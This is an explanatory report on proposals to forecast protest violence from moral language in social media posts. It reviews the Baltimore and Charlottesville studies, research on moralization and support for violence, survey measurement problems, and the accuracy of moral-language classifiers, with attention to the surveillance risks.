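# Forecasting Protest Violence from Online Moral Language, and the Surveillance Risks

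## The proposal and the claims it rests on

Forecasting protest violence from online moral language means counting social media posts that judge something right or wrong, and treating a sharp rise in the count as a warning that a protest may turn violent. Suppose residents plan a Saturday march against the closure of a city hospital. Software collects public posts about the march, and a classifier labels each one as moral or not moral. For most of the week it finds about 200 moral posts an hour, but on Thursday evening it finds 900. The system alerts the city's police, whose commanders can call in more officers, phone the organisers, change the route or leave things as they are.

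The proposal to forecast protest violence from online moral language comes mainly from *Moralization in social networks and the emergence of violence during protests* (Mooijman et al., 2018). Mooijman and colleagues compared millions of tweets with arrest records from the 2015 Baltimore protests, which followed the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man, from spinal injuries in police custody. They write that officials have to work out which protests will turn violent and where to send resources, and that policy makers could use social networks to "track and predict the emergence of violence at protests". They call the Baltimore result suggestive rather than conclusive and ask for replication. The US Army Research Laboratory sponsored the work but had no part in its design.

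Some accounts of the study dropped part of that caution. The University of Southern California's announcement, Gersema's *Social media posts may signal whether a protest will become violent*, kept the word "may". Engadget's *AI could predict violent protests through Twitter analysis* (2018) described the study as a step towards a real-time tool for forecasting clashes. Rice Business, the business school where Mooijman now works, makes the strongest claim of the three. According to its *When Moral Outrage Spreads Online, Protest Violence Becomes More Likely*, governments and law enforcement can "pinpoint the moments when moral outrage can turn deadly", provided they respect privacy.

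Researchers and companies have since offered similar tools, though most of these look for something other than moral words. *Predicting organized collective violence through hostile discourse in social media* (2025), from a university in Guayaquil, Ecuador, and the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes a classifier that uses multilingual language models to find wording that tends to precede organized violence, in any country. Its makers have published the trained models as a foundation for early-warning systems. Janson's *Getting ahead of the crowd*, an advertisement for the software company Fivecast, says that police can set the company's product to detect changes in sentiment before an event, including a lawful mass protest, and use the results to decide whether to take "pre-emptive action" or permit the event. Cyabra's *Track Early Signals of Civil Unrest Across Digital Platforms*, also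 a sales page, offers to "detect unrest before it happens". Neither page includes test results.

Police forces want warnings of this kind, and some already gather them by hand. In England and Wales, The Independent's *Elite police unit to monitor social media for anti-migrant posts* describes plans for a national team to flag early signs of unrest, after riots the year before exposed gaps in police planning. Hancock (2025), in *Diary of an internet intelligence investigation researcher*, recounts a day at Thames Valley Police when a supervisor told her of a possible direct-action protest that evening. She scanned social media and looked up the group's past protests, which had always been peaceful and brief, so the force had less need of its public order team. The group's record was the most useful information in her assessment, which did not involve counting moral words.

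### Moral language and its neighbours

Moral language, which the studies often call moral rhetoric, consists of words in a text that judge something right or wrong, such as "unjust", "betrayal" or "disgusting". Moralization is the process by which a person comes to see an issue as a matter of right and wrong rather than preference. Decety, Cohen and Cao (2025), in *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, use "moral conviction" for the attitude at the far end of that process, which its holder takes to be absolute and true for everyone. People can moralize an issue without posting about it, and they can write "unjust" out of habit or because the word gets attention.

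Moral outrage is anger at a perceived moral wrong. Moral disgust is another kind of moral expression, which *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* treats as a separate emotion. Hate speech, in the working definition of *Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media*, is abusive or threatening speech that attacks people, typically for attributes such as ethnicity, religion, sex or sexual orientation. In everyday use, a threat is a statement that the writer means to do harm, and incitement is urging other people to do it. Courts apply their own tests, which differ between countries. The invented posts below all concern the hospital march.

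| Term | Invented post |
|---|---|
| Moral language | "Closing the only hospital on this side of town is unfair to the people who paid for it." |
| Moralization | "I used to see this as a budget question. Now I think it's simply wrong, whatever it saves." |
| Moral outrage | "I'm shaking with rage. They sold our hospital to their friends." |
| Hate speech | "Immigrants filled those beds. They are filth and this town should be rid of them." |
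| Threat | "Councillor Reed, I know where you park. On Saturday I break your legs." |
| Incitement | "Everyone bring bricks on Saturday. We smash up the council offices at nine." |

A count of moral posts should include the first three, which are ordinary political speech. Mooijman and Hoover observe that long online discussions of unfairness and injustice often precede protests. The count may well miss the threat and the incitement, since neither contains a word of moral judgement, although these posts give police the clearest reason to act. *The (moral) language of hate* links hateful language with talk of purity and, to a lesser degree, loyalty, so a detector of moral language will catch some hate speech but won't be able to tell it from other moral posts.

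Most such detectors take their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004 and others extended. According to the theory, moral judgement draws on five evolved concerns that all cultures share but weigh differently. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* describes care as protecting others from suffering, fairness as justice and equal treatment, loyalty as allegiance to one's group, authority as respect for hierarchy and rules, and purity as sanctity and the avoidance of contamination. The corresponding violations are harm, cheating, betrayal, subversion and degradation. A rival theory, Morality-as-Cooperation, has seven domains, among them family, heroism and property. But Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, point out that detectors trained on labelled examples take only the vocabulary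 of Moral Foundations Theory. That makes "moral" a very wide category. For the Baltimore classifier, human coders marked tweets that related to any of the five foundations, and Gersema gives the example of a tweet offering prayers to the police force and their family, which falls under care and purity. A surge of either sympathy for the police or fury at them would therefore raise the count of moral tweets.

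### What counts as protest violence

Protest violence means physical harm to people or destruction of property at a protest, whether protesters, their opponents or the police commit it. Researchers seldom have a direct record of it, so they count something else, and their choice of measure affects what a warning would predict.

After studying tweets, Mooijman and Hoover ran experiments in which participants said how far they agreed that violence against far-right protesters was acceptable or justified. They measured participants' attitudes but did not observe them at a protest, and someone who agrees that violence is acceptable may never commit any.

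The Baltimore study used arrests as a proxy for violence because there were no hourly records of violence. Mooijman and Hoover call the proxy imperfect because police arrest people who have done nothing violent, violent people escape arrest, and the delay between the act and the arrest varies. A reporter argued in Gizmodo's *Police Are More Likely to Arrest You at a Protest* that the study had found a link between moral tweets and arrests, and had left out causes of violence such as unnecessary police force. The objection matters for any system that uses this proxy, because arrests also rise when commanders order more of them, so a model fitted to arrest counts partly reflects police behaviour.

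Violence can be measured directly, but this takes a lot of footage. In *Quantifying social media predictors of violence during the 6 January US Capitol insurrection*, Li, King and Uzzi (2024) used an archive of 1,113 videos from 6 January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the Capitol. Two assistants coded the violence they saw, and the researchers scored each five-minute interval by its most serious act: 1,500 points for a gunshot, 1,000 for an assault and 500 for other violence. They interpret the Baltimore study as having predicted arrests "but not outright violence".

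Unrest is broader still, and includes occupations, blocked roads and very large crowds that harm no one. *Social movements and collective behavior* cites a count of 2,809 major protests in 101 countries between 2006 and 2020, of which 22% involved barricades, 21% occupations, 19% looting or vandalism and 15% violence. That count separates looting and vandalism from violence, while the definition above includes them, so the share of protests that "turn violent" depends on the definition used. Some products that sound like violence warnings forecast only crowds. The demonstration in HSToday's *Predictive AI at the Tactical Edge* combined past protests, weather, maps and social media sentiment to estimate where people would gather, so that emergency managers could deploy in advance.

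### Three meanings of "predict"

Writers on this subject use "predict" for three different results, and only one of them would let a police force act on Thursday.

In the weakest sense, one thing predicts another if the two tend to occur together. In Baltimore, people posted nearly twice as many moral tweets as usual on days with violent protests. Mooijman and Hoover recognize that people may have been tweeting about violence that had already happened, in which case the increase could not have been used to forecast it.

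A stronger sense requires that the one come before the other. The usual tool is the Granger test, which asks whether the past of one series improves the prediction of another beyond what the second series' own past can do. Write V for violence (or its proxy) and M for the number of moral posts, each measured every hour. A simple version of the test fits

V(t+1) = a + b₁V(t) + b₂V(t−1) + c₁M(t) + c₂M(t−1) + error

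and checks whether c₁ and c₂ differ from zero. If they do, M "Granger-causes" V. The name promises too much. A rumour that police are about to clear a square could send up both the moral posts and, an hour later, the arrests, and M would pass the test without having caused anything. The relation can also run both ways, as it did in Baltimore, where moral tweets helped to predict later arrests and arrests helped to predict later moral tweets. Li and colleagues, who use the same kind of test, present their results conservatively, as evidence of a correlation.

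A forecast is a prediction made before the event and checked on cases the model was not fitted to. The Granger test does not require this. It can show that M carried information about V in one city during the fortnight the equation was fitted to, without showing whether the equation would work anywhere else. In *Listening to the Digital Pulse of Dissent*, Oswald (2026) fitted models to some years and tested them on others. Adding Google searches and Wikipedia page views to records of past violence generally improved the forecasts of armed conflict. In a companion study, edits to Wikipedia pages on contested subjects helped to forecast the monthly number of protests in 93 autocracies. Both studies show that online traces can help to forecast unseen cases, but neither uses moral language or predicts whether a particular march will turn violent.

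It is easy to slip from one sense of "predict" to another. The Baltimore study reports that one series came before another within a single set of protests. Rice Business's summary of the study says that tracking posts makes it possible to predict some violent protests, which most people will take to mean future protests.

### The six claims

To recommend that a police force buy and use such a system, one has to accept six claims.

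1. People who moralize a cause accept violence for it more readily. Mooijman and Hoover attach a condition, which they call perceived moral convergence: the person must also believe that others share their moral view of the issue.
2. Moralization shows in public posts, and machines can measure it. The people who post need to resemble the people who march, at least roughly, and the classifier has to cope with the slang and quarrels of a city for which nobody trained it.
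3. In past protests the measure rose before the violence. A rise during or after it would give no warning.
4. The measure can forecast protests not yet seen. It also has to add something to what a researcher like Hancock can find in an afternoon, and to do so without burying the police in false alarms, since most protests stay peaceful.
5. Authorities who receive the forecast reduce harm. They might open talks with the organisers or keep rival groups apart. They might equally send riot police to a march that would have passed off quietly, or arrest people beforehand.
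6. The harm avoided outweighs the cost to speech and assembly. That cost includes the chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or protest for fear of surveillance or punishment.

These claims don't all depend on one another. The forecast could work even if the psychology in claim 1 were wrong, because moral posts could still predict violence for some other reason. Claims 1 to 3 could also all be true while claim 4 was false. Moral posts might rise before every violent protest but rise just as steeply before hundreds of peaceful ones, and a study that looked only at a city where violence broke out would not reveal this.

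Claims 5 and 6 need a different kind of evidence, because analyzing tweets cannot establish what a commander will do with an alert. According to Janson's advertisement, police with good intelligence respond more proportionately. The Gizmodo reporter feared that a model like the Baltimore one would give police and technology companies an excuse to watch peaceful protesters. Both are guesses about how institutions will behave, and a more accurate classifier would not show which is right.

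## Moralization and the acceptance of violence

The first claim, that people who moralize a cause accept violence for it more readily, draws on research by the social psychologist Linda Skitka. She and her colleagues asked whether a moral attitude is just a strong attitude or a different kind of attitude. People with a moral conviction think everybody else ought to share it, while a person can care intensely about a football club without thinking that. Decety and colleagues summarize the research as showing that people resist weighing moral convictions against downsides and find it rewarding to act on them.

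Moralization is linked to the acceptance of violence because people who see an outcome as morally necessary care less about how it is reached. *Does crossing a moral line justify collective means?* (Pauls, Shuman and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2001 experiment by Skitka and Houston on the punishment of a guilty defendant. Participants who saw the matter in moral terms thought the punishment equally fair whether a court or a vigilante had imposed it.

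### Morality as a motive and as a brake

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai take this idea furthest in *Virtuous Violence* (2014), on which Mooijman and Hoover draw. They argue that most people who commit violence feel that it is right, or even obligatory, because it puts a relationship in order, as when a father beats a disobedient son or a gang avenges a dead member. On this view, a protester who throws a stone may believe he is doing his duty.

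The psychologist Albert Bandura held nearly the opposite. He argued that most people have moral standards that keep them from hurting others, so they must first switch those standards off to do harm, for instance by telling themselves that the victim deserved it. He called this moral disengagement. The political scientists Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason asked about it in surveys of Americans between 2017 and 2021. In expert testimony on the January 6 attack, published by Just Security (2023), they explain that moral disengagement lets people take part in violence while still thinking of themselves as good.

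The two theories lead to opposite interpretations of the hospital march. If Fiske and Rai are right, 900 moral posts an hour might mean that people are convincing themselves they have a duty to act. If Bandura is right, people who are thinking about right and wrong should be less likely to hurt anyone, and police should worry more about posts that make excuses for harm.

Nussio (2023), in *How Moral Beliefs Influence Collective Violence*, found some support for both. Interviewers asked 2,183 residents of Mexico City about lynching, which there usually means that a crowd beats a suspected thief. They described a man who robs a woman at knifepoint and a crowd that catches and "punishes" him, then asked respondents whether they would join in. A random half had just answered 38 questions about their own moral beliefs, and thinking about morality seems to have made them less willing. They averaged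 2.15 on a four-point scale, against 2.42 for the rest, and expressed compassion for the thief more often (20.6% against 13.7%).

The content of people's morals mattered as well. Respondents who put loyalty, authority and purity above care and fairness were more willing to join in, by 0.27 points for each point of difference on Nussio's measure. This result is correlational, although Nussio compared people within the same neighbourhood to rule out many local causes. Nussio did not examine moral conviction about a single issue, as Skitka does, so the results don't settle claim 1. But they are a reason to doubt forecasts based on a general count of moral words. People protesting about a hospital mostly talk of harm and unfairness, and in Mexico City the respondents who cared most about harm and fairness were less inclined to violence.

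### The Charlottesville surveys

The direct evidence for claim 1 comes from three surveys that Mooijman and Hoover published with their analysis of tweets and arrests. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. All three were about the August 2017 rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, where far-right protesters and counter-protesters clashed amid a dispute over the removal of Confederate monuments.

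Participants read a short description of the rally and then rated, from 1 to 5, four statements about whether protesting against the far right was a moral matter for them. Each participant's average rating was the measure of moralization. The researchers measured acceptance of violence with six statements rated from 1 to 7. Three approved of violence against far-right protesters, for example if it meant fewer far-right protests in future. The other three, which were reverse-scored, condemned violence or force, two of them even where it led to positive change.

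In the first survey (study 2 in the paper, after the Baltimore analysis), the researchers only tested whether the two scores were correlated. In studies 3 and 4, they added an experiment on moral convergence. After the moralization questions, they told a random half of the participants that, judging by their answers, most people in the United States shared their moral values and thought about the protest as they did, and told the other half that few people did. The feedback was made up and did not depend on the participants' answers.

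Each slope in the table is the rise in acceptance, in points on the seven-point scale, associated with a one-point increase in moralization.

| | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 275 | 201 | 289 |
| Mean acceptance of violence (1 to 7) | 2.74 | 3.12 | 3.49 |
| Slope, all participants | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Slope, "most people agree with you" | no such group | 0.52 | 0.49 |
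| Slope, "few people agree with you" | no such group | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| p-value for the difference between the two slopes | – | 0.049 | 0.001 |

Moralization was associated with acceptance of violence among people who believed others shared their view, but hardly at all among people who believed they were alone in it. The evidence for that difference in study 3 is thin, with a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 limit for significance. If the message made no difference to the slope, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in twenty. Study 3 alone would be a weak basis for a theory. Study 4 repeated it directly with more people and produced nearly the same slopes and a much smaller p-value, so the pattern is probably real for this question and this kind of participant.

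The link is also modest. Average acceptance stayed below 4, the midpoint of the scale, in every survey. The result of study 2 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.20, so moralization accounts for about 4% of the variation in acceptance between people. Based on the published means and slopes, someone at the top of the moralization scale who had heard that most Americans agreed would score about 4.3 in both study 3 and study 4, barely on the accepting side of the midpoint.

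Mooijman and Hoover write that moralization "can increase the acceptability" of violence, but they only measured how moral the issue already was to each participant. They randomly assigned only the message about other people. Somebody who has been attacked by the far right might both see the protest as a moral matter and accept violence, without the first causing the second. In study 2 the researchers checked that political orientation did not explain the link, but they could not rule out every other explanation.

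Both experiments also lacked a group that received no message, so it is unclear whether believing that others share their views makes moralizers more accepting of violence or believing that others don't makes them less so. In Study 2, where nobody received a message, the slope was 0.22. This is between the slopes for the two message groups, so both effects may occur.

Study 4 also offers an explanation based on certainty. Participants rated how certain they were of their attitude to the protest. Among those who had heard that most people agreed, those who moralized more strongly were more certain, and those who were more certain accepted violence more. This fits research reviewed by Decety and colleagues, in which perceived consensus makes people more likely to treat a moral view as objective fact and more confident in their judgments. However, the researchers did not vary certainty, and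 the confidence interval for its role only just excludes zero (0.01 to 0.13).

Members of the same research group have since tested convergence in other ways. Mohammad Atari described two of the experiments for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP, 2022). In one, participants imagined being invited to a Facebook group where either most members or only a few shared their moral values. Those who imagined the like-minded group were more willing to use extreme and illegal means to protect it. In the other, participants chose their most important value from a list of five and were then told that most Americans, or only a few, shared it. Those told that most Americans shared it reported more radical intentions and were slightly more willing to "fight and die" for the country. The effect was the same whichever value they chose. This does not fit easily with Nussio's finding that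 loyalty, authority and purity go with violence while care and fairness go against it. The outcomes differ, though, because Atari's participants stated intentions on behalf of a group or a country, while Nussio's respondents were thinking of a beating on their own street.

### Approving of a riot and joining one

Other findings are consistent with the Charlottesville surveys when participants judge somebody else's violence. In a brain-imaging study that Decety and colleagues review, college students first rated their moral convictions on issues such as abortion rights. In the scanner, they then rated how appropriate the violence was in photographs of protests. The effect of conviction depended on whether the protesters were on the student's side. When they were, activity in brain regions that process reward rose with both the strength of the conviction and the approval of the violence.

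The link is weaker for what participants say they would do themselves. Pauls and colleagues gave 163 Americans who had not voted for Donald Trump one of two invented news articles from the first days of his presidency. In one, Trump had ordered a register of all Muslims in the country, which most participants saw as a moral violation. In the other, the register covered only visitors from countries with many terror attacks. On a seven-point scale, reading about the register of Muslims raised willingness to take lawful action, such as demonstrating, from 3.60 to 4.58. It raised willingness to break rules peacefully, such as by blocking a street, from 2.57 to 3.06. Willingness to take violent action, such as breaking windows or joining a riot, went from 1.52 to 1.74, a difference that could be due to chance. A repeat with 191 people found the same pattern.

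Only the third study by Pauls and colleagues, a survey after Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris climate agreement, linked a moral violation to violence. The link was weak, with a standardized coefficient of 0.17 compared with 0.80 for lawful action. They conclude that moral violations push people towards every kind of action short of violence. That conclusion is limited because they dropped two questions, about clashing with police and with opposing demonstrators, whose answers correlated with both peaceful rule-breaking and violence. Such clashes were much of what happened in Charlottesville, so the violence scale leaves out the behaviour that matters most for this report.

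The results still fit the familiar fact that protesters can have moral convictions about their means as well as their ends. Before the 1960 sit-ins in Nashville, Tennessee, students who thought segregation was a grave wrong practiced taking insults and blows without hitting back, because they thought violence was wrong too. Such people would score high on Mooijman and Hoover's moralization scale and at the bottom of the acceptance scale, where three of the six statements are objections to violence. The average slope can be positive even if there are many such people. Their posts would also be full of moral language, so a classifier that counts it would rate a disciplined nonviolent campaign as a risk.

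Some supporters of violence, conversely, do not think of themselves as righteous. *The role of moral identity in ideological obsession and violent extremism* (2026) reports six studies of American partisans, environmentalists and other groups. People whose passion for a cause was obsessive tended to identify with villains rather than heroes, and this identification was associated with support for political violence. When the researchers put 179 Black Lives Matter supporters in a villain's role, their support for violence rose. These findings are not quite the reverse of Fiske and Rai's, since people who identified with villains also came to see villains as justified. But they cast doubt on the idea that talk of justice and duty is the usual sign of readiness to do harm.

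### What else predicts support for violence

Researchers who compare many possible predictors of support for political violence seldom single out moral conviction. *What Predicts Support for Political Violence?* uses machine learning to reanalyse observational and experimental studies from 1995 to 2025. It groups individual predictors into politically salient identities, psychological characteristics and attitudes towards one's political system. Moral conviction has no category of its own, though it might fall under psychological characteristics. Young adults were the most likely to support violence in many recent surveys, particularly American ones, and in two experiments they reacted most to attempts to raise or lower support. Gender made little difference to support, although it matters a great deal for who commits violence.

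Armaly and Enders, in *Who Supports Political Violence?*, found that the strongest predictors in their American survey were perceived victimhood, authoritarianism, populism and white identity. In *Predictors of Political Violence Outcomes among Young People*, Jahnke, Abad Borger and Beelmann (2022) pooled 95 samples of adolescents and young adults from 23 countries. The strongest correlation, 0.30, was with realistic threat, a perceived threat to a group's safety or resources. The correlation was 0.24 for aggression and 0.21 for group identification. The 0.20 for moralization in the first Charlottesville survey is close to the figure for group identification, and would rise to about 0.3 or 0.4 among people who believed that others agreed with them. Moralization is therefore reasonable to examine, but these results don't suggest examining it first.

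### Surveys that overstate support

Every finding so far about people's attitudes depends on their answering truthfully and carefully, and there is good evidence that many do not. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) ran four survey experiments with 4,904 Americans, and describe two faults in earlier surveys in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*. The questions left "violence" undefined, so respondents could have had anything from a shove to a murder in mind. The usual scale also offered five answers, four of which counted as support, so anyone answering at random had an 80% chance of being counted as a supporter. In one of their studies, 31% of participants failed a simple attention test. If all of them answered at random and nobody in the country supported violence, the survey would still show about 25% support (0.31 × 0.8).

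Westwood and colleagues instead described specific violent acts, offered a neutral answer and checked whether participants had understood the story. Their median estimate of support for violence was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in earlier work, and even under generous assumptions about inattentive participants it could not exceed 6.86%. They also found that inattention inflated the links between support for violence and its known predictors about fourfold. This inflation is more relevant to claim 1 than the estimates of support are.

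Kalmoe and Mason, whose questions were the main target, objected in *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence*. They point out that their own book had already shown how much answers depend on the question, from 1% of people reporting their own physical aggression in politics to 80% supporting the violence of the American Revolution. They also criticize the attention check, which asked participants to name the state where the violence in the story took place, because aggressive people are more likely both to miss such a detail and to endorse violence. Treating them as inattentive may therefore remove sincere answers. Westwood and colleagues answer in *Reply to Kalmoe and Mason* that their upper bound already includes inattentive participants, and that an independent team found the same bias with a different check.

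Westwood and colleagues make the stronger case about the level of support, and later findings are consistent with theirs. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from IDEA, a democracy institute at Ohio State University, reports on a survey in which an AI interviewer asked people what they had meant by their answers. Most of those who had endorsed violence had misunderstood the question, for instance by taking "force" to mean legal pressure. About 3% supported violence in the United States today. Kalmoe and Mason are right, however, that people's answers depend on the circumstances. In the Harvard Youth Poll, as quoted in Dreier Roundtable's *Fall 2025 Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), 28% of young Americans called political violence acceptable if the government violates individual rights, and 12% if an election is fraudulent.

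Only part of this criticism applies to the Charlottesville scale. It had a midpoint, and half its statements were reverse-scored, so someone who agreed with everything would score in the middle. But it left "violence" and "force" undefined. Participants clicking at random would also average about 4, well above the actual mean of 2.74 in study 2, so careless answers would have made the sample look more accepting of violence than it was. It is hard to tell whether they also steepened the slopes.

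IDEA notes that online recruitment can also inflate the number of extreme answers, because some respondents are bogus and people are less inhibited online. Nussio saw no sign of this in Mexico City, where 7.3% and 8% of people in two online pilot surveys admitted having joined a lynching, compared with 9.6% face to face. The sample's narrowness is harder to fix. Mooijman and Hoover's participants were Americans with an account on a task website, answering questions about one rally, and nothing in the sample indicates that they were protesters. Hruschka and Sabic-El-Rayess observe that Western settings also dominate research on support for terrorism, yet police anywhere might use the proposed tool.

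### From attitude to act

Even an accurate measure of approval would be far from predicting violence. In Nussio's survey, 45.2% said they would join the crowd in future, while 9.6% said they had ever done so. Some who had not may never have come across a captured thief, but the correlation between willingness and past participation was only 0.25. *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence*, based on a national survey of Americans from 2022 to 2024, reports that most people who support political violence in principle would not want to take part. Many of those who did expect to take part were open to giving up the idea. In its successor, *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, agreement that violence was justified for certain political aims rose slightly, while willingness to commit it against particular kinds of target did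 not change.

People often don't act on their views, even when acting is much easier than violence. In the climate study by Pauls and colleagues, every participant in the analysis wanted action on climate change and disapproved of Trump's decision. When they were offered the chance to sign a petition, write to their senators or give away part of a 50-cent bonus, 53% did none of the three.

The problem is worse for a forecaster when few protesters are violent. Suppose 5,000 people join the hospital march and 20 of them throw stones. A survey of 275 marchers would include about one stone-thrower, and the average view of the other 274 would reveal little about him. A rise in average acceptance of violence could still matter if it led a few more people to throw stones or made the crowd less likely to stop them. The Charlottesville data support neither possibility because they don't record anyone's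 actions.

Mooijman and Hoover accept that moralization and convergence are not sufficient for violence. They mention the number of violence-prone people in the crowd, outside agitators, and whether the organisers intend a peaceful march as other factors. But they also call the combination of outrage and convergence a prerequisite, and their results do not support this, because some participants with low moralization did not reject violence. A protest can also turn violent when police charge a calm crowd or opponents attack it, whatever the marchers think of violence.

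### Overestimating other people's outrage

The results of the Charlottesville experiments depended on how many people participants believed agreed with them, a belief the researchers created with a made-up message. Social media can create the same belief by accident. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*, William Brady and colleagues (2023) contacted Twitter users shortly after they had posted about politics and asked how outraged they had felt. Other people who read the same posts saw more outrage than the writers reported, and those who relied on social media to learn about politics overestimated it most. In further experiments, people who saw feeds full of posts whose outrage had been overestimated came to think that the network approved of angry talk and that its members were more extreme.

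For claim 1, this means that convergence can grow without people's beliefs changing. A resident who reads fifty furious posts about the hospital may conclude that the whole town shares her fury, when many of the writers were only mildly annoyed. If the Charlottesville results hold outside a survey, that mistake would make her moral view more likely to lead her to accept violence. Brady and colleagues did not measure acceptance of violence, so this last step is an inference.

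People misjudge their opponents as well. American partisans greatly exaggerate how much the other side supports violence, and *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence* (Mernyk, Pink and colleagues, 2022) reports that correcting this error lowered people's own support. More in Common's *From Our Archives* (2026) also reports that Americans overestimate their political opponents' support for violence. Here the danger comes from a sense of threat, which was also the strongest predictor in the meta-analysis by Jahnke and colleagues. Mooijman and Hoover suggest showing people the gap between perceived and actual agreement, which would apply their findings without involving the police.

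Software that only counts moral posts also can't distinguish agreement from hostility. Nine hundred moral posts an hour could come from a town united against the hospital's closure or from two camps condemning each other, but only the united town matches what participants were told in the high-convergence condition.

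## Measuring moral language by machine

Producing a figure such as 900 moral posts an hour takes five steps. Analysts choose which posts to collect. People label a sample by hand. Developers train a classifier on those labels or write a prompt for a large language model. The software scores the remaining posts, and someone adds up the scores by hour or day. Claim 2 holds only if the resulting count is reliable and reflects what people think.

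Even an accurate count of moral words may be a poor guide to people's moral views. The dataset paper *MFTCXplain* (2025) describes a 2021 study that compared people's use of words from a moral word list with their answers to a questionnaire about their moral concerns. Whether the two were related, and how closely, varied by moral foundation.

### From posts to an hourly count

For the Baltimore study, Mooijman and Hoover bought about 19 million tweets from the data seller Gnip. They selected tweets by location rather than hashtag, keeping those from cities where people protested over Gray's death. This meant they weren't limited to hashtags they had thought of, but it also brought in a great many tweets that had nothing to do with a protest.

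Three trained coders then labelled the 4,800 tweets used to build the classifier. Their agreement on whether a tweet was moral was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from tossing coins. Two coders therefore gave the same answer for about 82% of tweets.

Larger collections show less agreement. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) reports agreement scores of 0.34 for about 34,000 tweets and 0.38 for about 18,000 Reddit comments, so two coders gave the same answer only about two times in three. Agreement on single foundations was higher, from 0.52 to 0.71 for the tweets. Deciding that a tweet is not about purity seems easier than deciding that it has no moral content at all, and a count of moral posts depends on the second decision.

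The Baltimore classifier was a neural network trained on the 4,800 labeled tweets. It matched the coders on 89.01% of tweets, against 75.15% for a word list, the Moral Foundations Dictionary. Mooijman and Hoover got the 89% by cross-validation, training the network on part of the labeled tweets and testing it on the rest. The figure therefore measures accuracy on tweets like the ones the network learned from.

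The network then scored 18 million tweets. For each hour, Mooijman and Hoover counted the tweets under each of the five foundations and averaged the five counts, so a tweet that fell under two foundations counted twice. They preferred this count to the share of tweets that were moral, because the share rises when people tweet less about other things. The count, however, rises when people tweet more about everything. As a check, they ran their daily analysis with both measures.

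An analyst using a language model can skip the labelling and training and describe the categories in a prompt instead. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 per million input tokens (word fragments). If the prompt and post together take about 200 tokens, a million posts would cost about $30, plus the cost of the model's answers.

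### One post, three methods

Suppose a resident writes this before the hospital march: "Lovely, our 'caring' council shuts the hospital. March on Saturday, but anyone who brings a brick is betraying the patients."

A word-list program looks up each of the 20 words. If the list includes "caring" and "betray", the post gets two hits and counts as moral. That classification is right, but the program has recorded the council as caring when the writer meant the opposite. Some entries on these lists are surprising. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, give "kill", "protest" and "compassion" as examples of "moral-emotional" words, which express both judgement and feeling. If "protest" is on the list, a post that uses the word only to announce the time and place of a march counts as moral, so the number of moral posts rises before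 every protest, however people feel about it.

A network like the Baltimore one turns each word into a set of numbers that represents its meaning, processes the words in order and gives a yes or no for each foundation. Because it uses context, it can learn that "betraying the patients" is an accusation and "his face betrayed nothing" is not. It can learn to recognise sarcasm only from labelled examples where the coders noticed it. It would probably mark this post as care and loyalty.

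A language model would probably recognize the sarcasm and also mark care and loyalty. But it can find moral content where people see none. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Claude Sonnet 4 assigned three moral foundations to a Reddit comment urging someone to report the theft of her cat, while no human coder marked any. An independent expert sided with the models in most such cases, so the coders may have been too strict. Either way, a system that uses this model will count moral language in personal disputes unrelated to protest.

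All three methods would correctly count the resident's post as moral under the definition. But the resident is telling people not to be violent, and the post still brings the police's alert closer. The count leaves out whom the writer condemns and for what. Friedman, Wheelock and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Social Regard*, make this point about any single score for a whole message. Their example is "How can they do this to the children??", which is hostile to one group and protective of another. They trained a model to find each person or topic in a message and score whether the writer opposes or defends it, thinks it harmful or helpful, and sees it as a victim or as someone receiving help. Such a model might distinguish anger at the council from anger at people with bricks, which the Baltimore classifier was not built to do.

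Other kinds of post cause trouble too. The errors in this table are the likely ones, not test results.

| Kind of post | Invented example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm with no moral word | "Brilliant. Who needs an emergency room anyway?" | A word list misses it. A trained network may take it for praise. |
| Quotation | "The mayor called us 'a disgrace'. We're printing T-shirts." | All three methods may count the mayor's judgement as the writer's. |
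| News report | "Court told that hospital director cheated pension fund" | A word list counts "cheated". A language model's answer depends on whether the prompt asks about mentioning a wrong or condemning it. |
| Reclaimed slur | "Queers for the hospital! Meet at ten by the fountain." | Software that has learned to link slurs with hatred may label a friendly invitation as hostile. |

Fu and Rizoiu's detector estimates how hateful a post is and uses that estimate to adjust its moral scores, so a mistake about a slur could also change the moral label.

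### Accuracy since 2018

The best recent detectors are good on the kind of text they were trained on and much weaker on other text. Fu and Rizoiu compared several of them using the AUC, which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen post with a given moral label above a randomly chosen post without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Mformer is a set of smaller language models fine-tuned (given further training) on labelled tweets, Reddit comments and news. MoVa is a method of prompting large language models, and Qwen is a large model given a plain prompt. CHARM is Fu and Rizoiu's own detector, a fine-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters.

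| Test posts | Mformer | MoVa | Qwen | CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Reddit comments | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Tweets in four languages | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Instagram comments in Brazilian Portuguese | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

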